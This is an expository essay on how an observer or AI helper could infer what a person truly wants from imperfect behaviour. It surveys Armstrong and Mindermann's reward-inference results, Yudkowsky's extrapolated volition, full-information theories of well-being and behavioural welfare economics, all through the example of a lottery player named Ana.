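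An observer wants to know R but can at best see π. Armstrong and Mindermann make his task as easy as possible by assuming that he knows π perfectly. In Ana's case, he could predict whether she would buy a ticket at any given price, how she would react to hearing the odds, and what she would say about it on Sunday.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Suppose someone claims that all Ana wants is to own as many socks as possible. This claim fits everything she does if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces her actual behaviour. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it means that observation by itself cannot rule out any claim about what she wants.

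Some ambiguity would remain even if Ana never made mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adding a bonus to a person's reward function for being in a certain situation doesn't change her choices, as long as the bonuses she should expect to collect later are subtracted. This is because all her options in that situation gain the same amount. An observer could resolve this ambiguity by watching a rational person in enough different environments, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this need not be enough if she may be irrational.

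A wrong guess can also leave Ana much worse off. The regret of a helper's policy is how much less value Ana gets from it, by her own reward function, than she would get from the best possible policy. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which his regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. He can't rule out that this reward function is Ana's.

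This follows from comparing a reward function with its exact opposite. Any gain the helper's policy makes under one is an equal loss under the other, so his two regrets always add up to the same total. That total is also the highest regret possible under either function, so at least one of his regrets must be half of it or more.

For example, suppose the helper manages Ana's 10 dollars, and every dollar he puts in the wrong place is wasted. If he puts it all into tickets or all into savings, he might waste all 10. If he splits it evenly, he is certain to waste 5, and no other plan guarantees a smaller loss. A helper with good reason to think that Ana probably wants to save could expect to waste much less, but he couldn't have got that reason from her behaviour alone.

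### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler theories, a policy known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem. Scientists use this policy to choose among the many theories that fit their data. It seems to count against the sock theory, which needs a bizarre planner to explain why someone obsessed with socks keeps buying lottery tickets. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

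They describe three "degenerate" explanations, which fit any behaviour whatsoever:

| Reward function | Planner | What this means for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 to everything | Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | She wants nothing and acts anyway |
| Gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
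| Gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | She wants to do anything else and fails every time |

All three explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any explanation that fits Ana must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, because running its planner on its reward function does so. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of what she does, and each of these three is that description plus a few lines of code.

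We also can't use simplicity to tell an explanation from its mirror image. Suppose Ana wants to save but often gives in to temptation. The mirror image reverses her reward function, so that she wants *not* to save, and also reverses her planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever she wants. The two changes cancel out, so the mirror image predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. But a helper who believed it would try to reduce Ana's savings.

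Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency for irrelevant numbers to influence judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and a full explanation would have to include why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to include a position on what is rational where people disagree, as they do about some well-known puzzles involving risky choices.

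This part of the argument is weaker, because an explanation can contain more information than the behaviour it explains and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. A list of everything that has ever happened could replace the laws of physics and fit the data perfectly, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Perhaps people's behaviour comes from something like desires and errors, and the shortest program that imitates Ana would contain both.

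Even if so, the mirror image would be about equally short. Ana's helper has to decide which version is true, because he will act on the reward function alone. A physicist wouldn't need to decide between two versions of a theory that differ only by a pair of minus signs that cancel out, because both make the same predictions.

Other definitions of simplicity don't seem to fix this. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that degenerate explanations still do well. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations in the table, but they expect others to take their place.

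### Everyone needs an assumption

In the second row of the table, Ana wants exactly what she does. This is the extreme form of the view that behaviour reveals what people really want. It fits everything she does, but so do the other rows. Someone who prefers it is assuming that people do what they most want, and that assumption didn't come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions like this, about which desires people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

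Hardly anyone accepts the second row without exceptions. It implies that if Ana means to buy five tickets but miscounts and buys four, she wanted four. Most economists would call the miscount a slip, but they are then relying on a view about which behaviour is a mistake, just as her brother is when he calls the tickets a mistake.

To trust what Ana says, her brother also has to assume that her words are better evidence of what she wants than her purchases are. Her regret on Sunday is more behaviour, so it is part of her policy, and all the explanations in the table account for it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

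Yet people judge each other's desires and mistakes every day, and often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this means people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Those assumptions may well be good. When Ana miscounts her tickets, nobody seriously doubts that she made a mistake. But it is harder to find an assumption about the tickets themselves that both Caplan and Ana's brother would accept.

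### Looking inside the head

Yudkowsky's main reply to Wei Dai was that a helper doesn't have to rely on choices alone. He wanted to identify the systems in people's heads that produce their choices and ask which parts work like values and which like probabilities, though he expected some overlap. He thought cognitive psychology had already made a good deal of progress on this.

Yudkowsky gave the example of two spinners, one of which is one-tenth red and the other nine-tenths red. Someone says she would rather have a chocolate ice cream if the first lands on red than a vanilla one if the second does. Perhaps she likes vanilla more but for some odd reason thinks that the mostly red spinner almost never lands on red. Most people would guess that she prefers chocolate, because they have some idea of what is probably going on in her head. He argued that if they could look, they would find her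 estimating the odds, imagining how much she would like each flavour, and combining the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She might want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that she is probably behind. These opposite desires lead to the same call because each is paired with a different judgment about who is ahead.

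If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code and see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But this only works if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to decide whether a pattern of activity is an estimate of the odds or, say, a feeling of excitement.

Looking inside Ana's head could distinguish mistaken Ana from keen Ana, which her purchases couldn't, but it would require assumptions about what the findings mean. Those assumptions may be easier to defend than the assumption that she wants whatever she does, because a researcher could test whether what looks like her estimate of the odds changes when the odds do, across many other tasks. Such tests could provide good evidence that Ana had overestimated her chances. Looking inside the head of a drinker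 who knows all the facts would be less helpful, because finding both a craving and a wish to stop wouldn't settle which one a friend should help him act on.

### Building biases into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program designed to infer preferences and biases together. It calculates how probable many possible combinations of desires, beliefs and biases are, given what someone has done. It allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which a reward *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures the strength of the bias. Someone who discounts this way might prefer 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, she would change her mind and take the 100.

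In their examples, a simulated person walks through a small grid of streets looking for lunch. The shortest way to the vegetarian café goes past a donut shop. If she doesn't foresee the temptation, she sets off for the café and ends up eating donuts. If she does foresee it, she might take a longer route that avoids the shop. The detour would make little sense if she simply wanted donuts, so it is evidence that she prefers the café and knows she is easily tempted. Ana's brother could get the same kind of evidence if he saw her cross the road to avoid the lottery counter.

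In one test, the person made three trips. She had donuts on the first and last, and took the detour to the café on the second. A model with no present bias inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the second trip as random error. Evans and colleagues' program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%. When they showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% also thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this could easily have been an even split. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the person's tastes or beliefs explained her behaviour by temptation less often than by a false belief or a simple preference for one shop.

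Evans and colleagues built the assumption that giving in to temptation is a mistake into their program, rather than inferring it from the data. They specified which biases were possible and how likely each was to begin with, and they took a person's preferences to be whatever remained once the discounting was removed from her choices. Someone who thought that the preferences of Ana's Friday self counted just as much could write a different program and get a different answer from the same data. Evans and colleagues also judged the program by whether its results agreed with people's judgments, and said that finding another standard was a priority for future work.

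If the assumptions about a person's biases are right, those biases can make it easier to tell what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well a robot could infer their goals. In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic and the robot had to work out which of four sets of priorities the driver had. A driver who planned well ahead drove in much the same way whatever the priorities were, so the robot learned almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed would go off the road to overtake, which gave the robot about half of the information it needed.

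But the robot had to account for the bias. When Chan and colleagues had it assume that a biased person was rational apart from random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better than this when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it was wrong about the strength.

The experiments used simulated people partly because nobody can look up a real person's reward function. Asking volunteers what they wanted and comparing their answers with the robot's guesses would have required assuming that no bias affected the answers. So the experiments show what a robot could learn if it had the right theory of someone's biases, but they can't show that anyone has the right theory of Ana's.

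Another approach is to learn the connection between behaviour and desires from examples. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a model on behaviour with known reward functions, then used it to infer the rewards behind new behaviour. They prove that with enough data, and under standard assumptions, the method is as accurate as the behaviour allows. It worked well in simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations were very poor, and it didn't need a theory of how the demonstrator goes wrong. However, the new behaviour must come from the same kind of source as the examples.

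That is easier to guarantee for a simulated robot than for a person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's errors, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same over time. But people learn, so Ana might buy fewer tickets each year as she comes to understand the odds. An average of all her purchases would then describe neither what she wanted at the start nor what she wants now.

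The examples also need correct labels. For a robot task, researchers can choose the reward function themselves. To use the method of Schwarzer and colleagues on lottery players, they would need records from many players whose real wishes they already knew. They could label each player with what she says she wants, what she does after learning the odds, or what makes her happiest, and the model would learn to predict whichever label they chose.

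## What a person would want if fully informed

Many philosophers would label Ana by what she would prefer if fully informed. Some take this to be what she truly wants, but more often they take it to be what is good for her. Both are normative assumptions, but they have wider appeal than the assumption that she wants whatever she chooses, since most people can remember wanting something only because they didn't know enough about it.

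Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives examples of actual wants that miss a person's good. A woman is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Someone else would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it. (Economists who look for "true" or purified preferences use a related standard, which DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes as what a person would have chosen without the distortions that psychologists have found.)

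### Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) considered defining a person's good as what they would desire now if they correctly foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to them. Ana would have to picture a year of Fridays with tickets, a year without them, and whatever she would do with the 520 dollars, then see which she wanted. Sidgwick doesn't seem to have settled on this definition, but later philosophers took it up.

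Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it might affect her. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it. As Velleman (1988) explains, the person has to consider only information that is available and relevant. Available information is roughly what the science of her day accepts and what public evidence supports. It is relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire.

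Ana's treatment would be to remind herself at the counter that someone who buys five tickets a week waits about 7,700 years, on average, for a win. Her desire is rational if she still wants the tickets after enough of these reminders, however poor an investment the tickets are, and irrational if the desire fades.

But harmless desires might fade too. A woman who keeps reminding herself that she likes Christmas carols only because of what she associated with them as a child may come to like them less, and even her affection for her mother might fade. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this is no distinction, because what "would" happen in therapy is just as hypothetical as what conceivably could. That objection seems hasty, since saying that a dropped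 cup would break is different from saying that it conceivably could. Still, Brandt's answer wrongly counts a love of carols as irrational in anyone for whom it really would fade.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, instead asked what a fully informed person would want his actual self to want. Take an actual person, A, and imagine an improved version, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. Something is good for A if it satisfies a want that A+ would want A to have, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's actual circumstances. A+ may want something quite different for himself. For example, he doesn't want more information, because he already has it all, but he may well want A to learn more.

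Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids instead, even though he also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Railton adds that the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, and that Lonnie-Plus's wish reflects those facts but doesn't make the liquids good for him.

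The change from Brandt to Railton matters for Ana if she enjoys the daydream and knowing the true odds would spoil it. After Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, she would no longer want the tickets. But Ana-Plus, who would find the draw dull herself, might still want the actual Ana to keep enjoying it on Fridays. On Railton's account, then, the tickets could be good for Ana even though she would stop buying them as soon as she learned the odds.

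How much Ana-Plus knows also matters. If she knows the winning lottery numbers, she will want Ana to skip every losing draw, and by the same standard fire insurance is bad for anyone whose house doesn't burn down. That standard could describe how things turn out for people, but we can't use it to judge whether they chose badly. Brandt avoids the problem by counting only available information, since nobody knows the numbers in advance. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that this limit makes a person's good depend on the science of her day. Smoking, for instance, was bad for people long before anyone had the evidence.

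### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the most detailed account of how far to take this kind of reasoning. He wanted a very powerful AI to act on what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. His first example, though, involves just one man and a diamond.

Fred wants the diamond, which is in box B. He thinks it is in box A and asks for box A. Yudkowsky gives four ways of saying why it is no help to hand it over:

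- Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and he would have been happier with box B.
- He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B, whereas if he gets box B he will be satisfied.
- He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and asked for box A only because he guessed that it was the one.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

Fred is an easy case because all four reasons favor the same box. In Ana's case, the reasons may conflict. Every Sunday she wishes she had kept the money, but if she would still buy the tickets knowing the true odds, her request doesn't rest on a factual error as Fred's does.

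A friend who knows all this can help Fred in several ways. He can advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, or simply give him box B. He can destroy box A, or secretly move the diamond into it. He can also let Fred make the mistake, so that Fred takes more care over boxes in future. The friend who opens the boxes and the friend who secretly moves the diamond agree about what Fred wants, so their views of what he wants can't explain why one is more respectful than the other.

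Most questions about what someone would want are harder than this, and Yudkowsky proposed three measures of the difficulty, which he called ad hoc. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. The examples about Ana are invented:

| Distance | How the person would see the result now | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | It is her actual decision | Ana buys five tickets |
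| Short | She would readily agree once someone explained it | She would buy fewer if she knew the odds |
| Medium | She would need long education and argument, and then it would seem obvious | She would give up the lottery after some years of handling savings |
| Long | She would find it incomprehensible, rather than annoying or outrageous | She would want something for which she now has no concept |

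Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Ana might keep playing if she learned the odds on a good day but stop if she learned them on a bad one. Muddle is how far the result contradicts itself. Yudkowsky's example is a man who won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain indignantly if he doesn't. Fred would be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that he might be wrong or to discuss what should happen if he was, but was still outraged to find box A empty.

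Some errors are not about facts like the location of a diamond. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. Someone who could look inside Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. With less hatred he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of Fred's volition, although this is a medium-distance judgement. (He would not help with a murder in any case.)

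This resembles Alexander's distinction between goals and urges, but Yudkowsky adds a condition that helps with the awkward case of gay people who wished they were straight. He supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred realised that celestial beings are a myth. The gay teenager's wish to be straight might not last.

### When Fred still disagrees

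Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky thought people were too unreliable at working out what others would want, and too inclined to meddle in their lives "for their own good". Nobody, he argued, should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He mentioned parents and children as an exception that society recognises.

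Yudkowsky thought a powerful system needed different rules. In his example, Fred has a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between killing Fred with such a genie and killing him with a bullet.

The example is convincing about lethal wishes. It shows that someone who gives Fred a genie can't excuse himself by saying that Fred had been warned, and the same is true of a friend who hands over a loaded gun. But the example supports less than it may seem to, because the remedy in both cases is to refuse the request, which is much less intrusive than granting Fred some other wish that he never made and still rejects.

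Yudkowsky's proposed rules made a similar distinction, giving people's distant future selves considerable power to say "stop" but much less power to say "do this". Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Later in the same document, he removed the rules about "stop" and "do this" from the AI's starting design and kept them only as a guess about what would make a nice place to live.

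### Comparing lives one hasn't lived

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. To say which of Ana's possible lives would be best for her, Ana-Plus, her fully informed counterpart, has to know what each life is like. If some experiences teach things that no description can convey, it seems that she has to live the lives herself.

Ana-Plus could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But suppose one of them is the life of a woman who has never left her village and whose contentment depends on knowing nothing else. Ana-Plus can't have that contentment if she remembers a thousand other lives. She could instead forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience the village as the villager does, but she would have nothing to compare it with, and the judgments she made in different lives might conflict.

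Rosati (1995) raises the related objection that what people can appreciate depends on their character and outlook, and no one can have every outlook at once. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that these theories remove limits that are a large part of what enables people to value things as they do.

Sidgwick had similar doubts about comparing pleasures, and asked whether any mind is ever a "perfectly neutral and colourless medium" for imagining them. Hungry people overrate food and people who have just eaten underrate it. Waiting for a calm moment doesn't solve this, because a calm judge will undervalue pleasures that need excitement. When an old man warns a young one that some pleasure isn't worth what he would give up for it, the young man can't tell whether his adviser remembers how good it was, or was ever able to feel it fully. Plato claimed that philosophers have tried both sensual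 and intellectual pleasures and prefer the intellectual ones, but Sidgwick replied that philosophers might just be bad at enjoying sensual ones.

Yet Sidgwick went on making such comparisons and relying on them. He advised making them repeatedly, in different moods, and trusting the result more when they agree. This gives only a rough ranking, but that is often enough. Lonnie doesn't have to sample every possible life to find out that milk will make him sicker. Railton also accepts that A+ might find several options equally appealing, in which case they tie for best. He even suggests that A+ is dispensable, since a good enough theory of how beliefs affect desires would let someone work out A's good directly from the facts about him, though nobody has such a theory. So Sobel and Rosati have a strong case against a complete ranking of the lives a person might lead, but a much weaker one against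 particular comparisons.

### Why Ana should listen to Ana-Plus

Even if Ana-Plus could exist, she might be a stranger to Ana. She would know everything, find most of Ana's pleasures childish, and perhaps share none of her attachments. Rosati doubts that what such a person wants has any authority over the actual person, and critics including Velleman have raised the same doubt about Brandt's patient. Murphy compares this doubt to a complaint about the political philosopher John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would choose in an imaginary situation. The complaint is that it isn't obvious why choices nobody made should bind anyone. In Sobel's darker version, the informed self thinks the actual self is so limited that she would be better off dead.

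This objection is damaging because the theories owe much of their appeal to the opposite idea. Loeb says that tying a person's good to her own motives is attractive because she might otherwise have no reason to take an interest in it. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the underlying intuition is that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own.

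Railton tries to prevent the problem by asking A+ what he would want if he were in A's place. He concedes that A+ might be psychologically unable to put his own desires aside. He treats this as a measurement problem, like when asking people about their preferences changes those preferences, and says it calls for caution rather than scepticism.

He gives a better answer when he explains why anyone would consult an informed self. People who wonder whether something they want is really good for them usually feel that they know too little or haven't thought it through. Such a person would worry less if she learned that with full information she would still want herself to want it, and more if she learned the opposite. On this view, Ana-Plus gets her authority from Ana's own doubts, so she has authority only on the matters Ana doubts. If Ana wonders whether she has the odds right, what she would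 want at the true odds answers her question, but a dislike of lotteries that Ana-Plus bases on some theory Ana couldn't follow does not address that doubt.

Rosati later went further, writing that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject every theory that equates welfare with satisfied desire. Anyone who agrees with her still has to answer Loeb's question of why people should care about a good that may have no connection to what they want.

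### Who decides what counts as thinking clearly

What Ana ends up wanting may depend on the order in which she learns things. Stories of big winners may strike her as sad if she has already heard about a neighbour who gambled away his house, but if she hears about the winners first, the neighbour's story may seem preachy. Railton suggests that A could become A+ through many small changes of belief, each with a fairly definite effect on A's desires, but admits it is "a big 'if'" whether every order would lead to the same desires. He also points out that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so a complete set of true beliefs might determine a person's desires too. This is weak evidence, because it comes from people who all know very little compared with A+, and because their desires may have influenced their beliefs.

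Yudkowsky expected a person's conclusions to depend on how they learned. In one of his examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could say how to program an AI, and the different people he could become would write different programs. Even so, Fred's current wishes apply. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with them. If Ana would make the same choice whatever order she learned things in, there is a fact about what she would want. Otherwise, a helper who acts on one of her possible choices has made the decision for her.

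Someone also has to decide which changes to a person count as improvements. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano although he knows the money could save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. It also describes Ernesto, who is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't face it, but he would want himself to do it if he could reflect dispassionately.

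Vivid imagination makes Denny more inclined to give, but it may be what Ernesto should avoid while he is thinking about the knife. Anyone who recommends vivid imagination to Denny and detachment to Ernesto seems to have already decided that Denny should give and Ernesto should live.

One could instead tell both men to imagine every consequence equally vividly. But Velleman objected to Brandt that there is no single correct way to represent a fact, and that different representations affect people differently. Ana could remind herself that she would have to wait 7,700 years for a win or, if there are 10 million tickets in each draw, that about five of them win every week. Both statements follow from the same odds, but the first might make her stop wanting to play, while the second might lead her to buy another ticket.

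The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases a person's good on her wants should correct those wants at all. People check that a watch is working because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right and there would be no reason to fix it. Sobel's bride suggests an answer. She wants to marry a man as she imagines him, and information would let her respond to him as he is. This is a good reason to give people accurate beliefs about their options, but it less clearly justifies making them cleverer, calmer or kinder.

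Yudkowsky's solution relied on people's own wishes. Before asking what Fred wants, the AI would ask which of his desires he wants it to consider. But somebody has to design the procedure for asking Fred this, and Yudkowsky admitted that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". He hoped a satisfactory first version could correct itself, though he acknowledged that different first versions might lead to different final ones.

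Clear thinking isn't neutral on every point either. In *Collective Volition*, a June email, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that one should ask what extrapolated people would decide, not only what they would want. One of his examples is the choice between looking for the best option and settling for one good enough. An adviser who assumes that a clear-headed Ana would look for the best use of her 10 dollars has already made that choice for her.

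### Factual errors and changes of outlook

These objections have little force against correcting Ana's odds. Her brother only has to change one belief, which doesn't take an all-knowing adviser and leaves her recognisably Ana. She doesn't have to compare different lives. Murphy suggests that a theory requiring less than full information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, and a theory for cases like this one could require very little. People also answer such limited questions with some confidence. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving.

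It would be harder to say what Ana, who has never had savings, would want if she knew what having them was like. She could find out by putting her 10 dollars aside every week for a year, but the year might also make her value security more than she does now. If at the end of the year she preferred saving, that would be some evidence that she had been missing something. It would be better evidence if she still preferred it after going back to the lottery for a few months.

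Sidgwick observed that people commonly think the pleasures of a religious life require a conversion, or a complete change of nature. Suppose Ana would give up gambling if she joined a strict church, and would be grateful for the rest of her life. If she never joined, she would be glad not to be one of its members. In either case, she could know all the ordinary facts about the life she didn't lead. Her brother would have to count the church's teaching as fact to say that only the convert is fully informed. He may believe that it is, but then he is no longer correcting a mistake about lotteries, and he owes Ana an argument for the religion.

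## Whether removing the errors leaves a set of true preferences

Ana's brother can correct her odds because anyone can look up the true ones. Economists have tried to go further by removing every error from a person's choices and treating the ranking that remains, her purified preference, as a measure of how well off she is.

They need such a method because experiments contradicted the assumptions behind the older one, which inferred people's preferences from their choices. *Debiasing or regularisation* describes the consensus before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, which was that people have complete and consistent preferences, that irrelevant details of a situation don't affect them, and that choices reveal them. Experiments showed that irrelevant details matter a great deal. In one by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), two groups of students could go home with either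 a coffee mug or the same sums of money. Students who were asked to choose between the mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it back for gave a median of $7.12.

Being told that a mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at $7.12 rather than $3.12. But as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, this doesn't show whether the first value is too high or the second too low. They contrast the mug with household energy, where customers who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have made a mistake, because the cheaper tariff is better whatever anyone thinks of it. There is no comparable standard for ranking a mug against five dollars.

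Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, distinguish a person's revealed preferences from her normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They list five factors that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices between now and later. Ana's choice to buy lottery tickets involves at least two of these, since the odds are hard to grasp and savings pay off later. The list is a good guide to which choices deserve suspicion, but someone still has to work out what the person's interests are.

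### Better off by whose judgement

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed changing how options are presented to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard is close to the full-information theories of a person's good, except that an official has to apply it to the public.

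Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever food is displayed more prominently. Joe, one of the customers, takes fruit when the fruit is at the front and cake when the cake is. The director has to put something at the front, and she can't give Joe what he would choose on his own, because his choice depends on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange the counter to make her customers as well off as possible, and that objecting to this as paternalism is incoherent.

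The director can hardly avoid influencing Joe, but to make him better off by his own judgement, she has to know whether he judges fruit or cake to be better for him. Thaler and Sunstein wrote in an earlier paper that when the display significantly affects what customers select, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". In that case, Joe may have no judgement for her to follow. Infante and colleagues observe that the argument requires Joe to have an underlying preference that stays the same however she arranges the counter, and that Thaler and Sunstein never defend this assumption.

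The director could simply say that she puts fruit at the front because it is healthier. That is a respectable reason, but it makes her like a parent who limits a small child's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's health, but the child isn't mistaken about what he wants.

### Counting only the choices that don't conflict

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a rule that requires less guesswork. Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference*, sets it out formally. Each choice has a menu, A, and an "ancillary condition", d, a feature such as the layout of the counter that may affect behaviour but that the planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. C(A, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Option x counts as better than option y only if y is never in C(A, d) when both are on the menu, meaning that the person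 never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose the cafeteria also sells a dry sandwich, and the director watches Joe under three layouts:

| Food at the front | What Joe takes |
|---|---|
| Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake | Cake |
| Sandwich | Fruit |

Joe never takes the sandwich, so the rule ranks both fruit and cake above it. But he has chosen cake over fruit and fruit over cake, so the rule doesn't rank those two. Bernheim and Rangel advise the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

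Watching Joe for longer would only make this worse. If he takes the sandwich once, on a day when he is in a rush, it no longer ranks below the other foods, and nothing he does later can restore the ranking. So that the rule can rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel let the planner discard "suspect" choices, made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information or carry out his decision. If a pillar hid the fruit on the day Joe took cake, the director can ignore that day and rank fruit above cake.

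If Joe could see everything, she can't use that excuse. She might say that the prominent cake tempted him and so impaired his choice, but a cake lover could reply that the prominent fruit distracted him from what he really wanted.

Other conflicts have obvious answers. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, imagines someone who normally prefers apples to bananas but picks a box of bananas because he thinks it contains peaches. This person is in the same position as Fred, who asked for the wrong box. Oliver opposes most attempts to correct inconsistent choices, but he accepts correction here because the person has plainly misunderstood his options. The same reasoning applies to Ana if she has the odds wrong, but not to Joe, who understands his options.

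Joe may not be inconsistent. Oliver suggests that food at the front of a counter might seem fresher, or might make a customer think about how it would go with the rest of his meal. Fruit at the front and fruit at the back would then be different options for Joe, although the director counts them as the same.

### The rational agent in the shell

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent always knows what it wants, but the shell gives it poor information, makes mistakes in its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. The economist must therefore see through the shell to the preferences inside. Infante and colleagues object that the method only makes sense if people are like this, and that no psychological theory describes such an agent. They don't accuse anyone of believing the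 picture literally.

A psychologist can explain Joe's choices by saying that the display affects his attention, which in turn affects how much weight he gives to taste and health. She doesn't need to call any particular pattern of attention correct. Identifying the inner agent with the slow, reflective side of the mind rather than the fast, automatic side doesn't help either. The slow system evolved later, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect it can make decisions without the system it was added to.

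A choice can be an error even if psychologists can explain it without calling it one. They can also explain why a child thinks that seven eights are fifty-four without calling the answer wrong, and it is still wrong. But arithmetic has a right answer that doesn't depend on the child, and it isn't clear that a choice between cake and fruit has a right answer that doesn't depend on the person choosing.

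Infante and colleagues test this with a character called SuperReasoner. Thaler and Sunstein had mocked the idea that ordinary people have Einstein's intellect, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. SuperReasoner has all three and knows every published fact, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. The question is whether he would still take whichever food was at the front.

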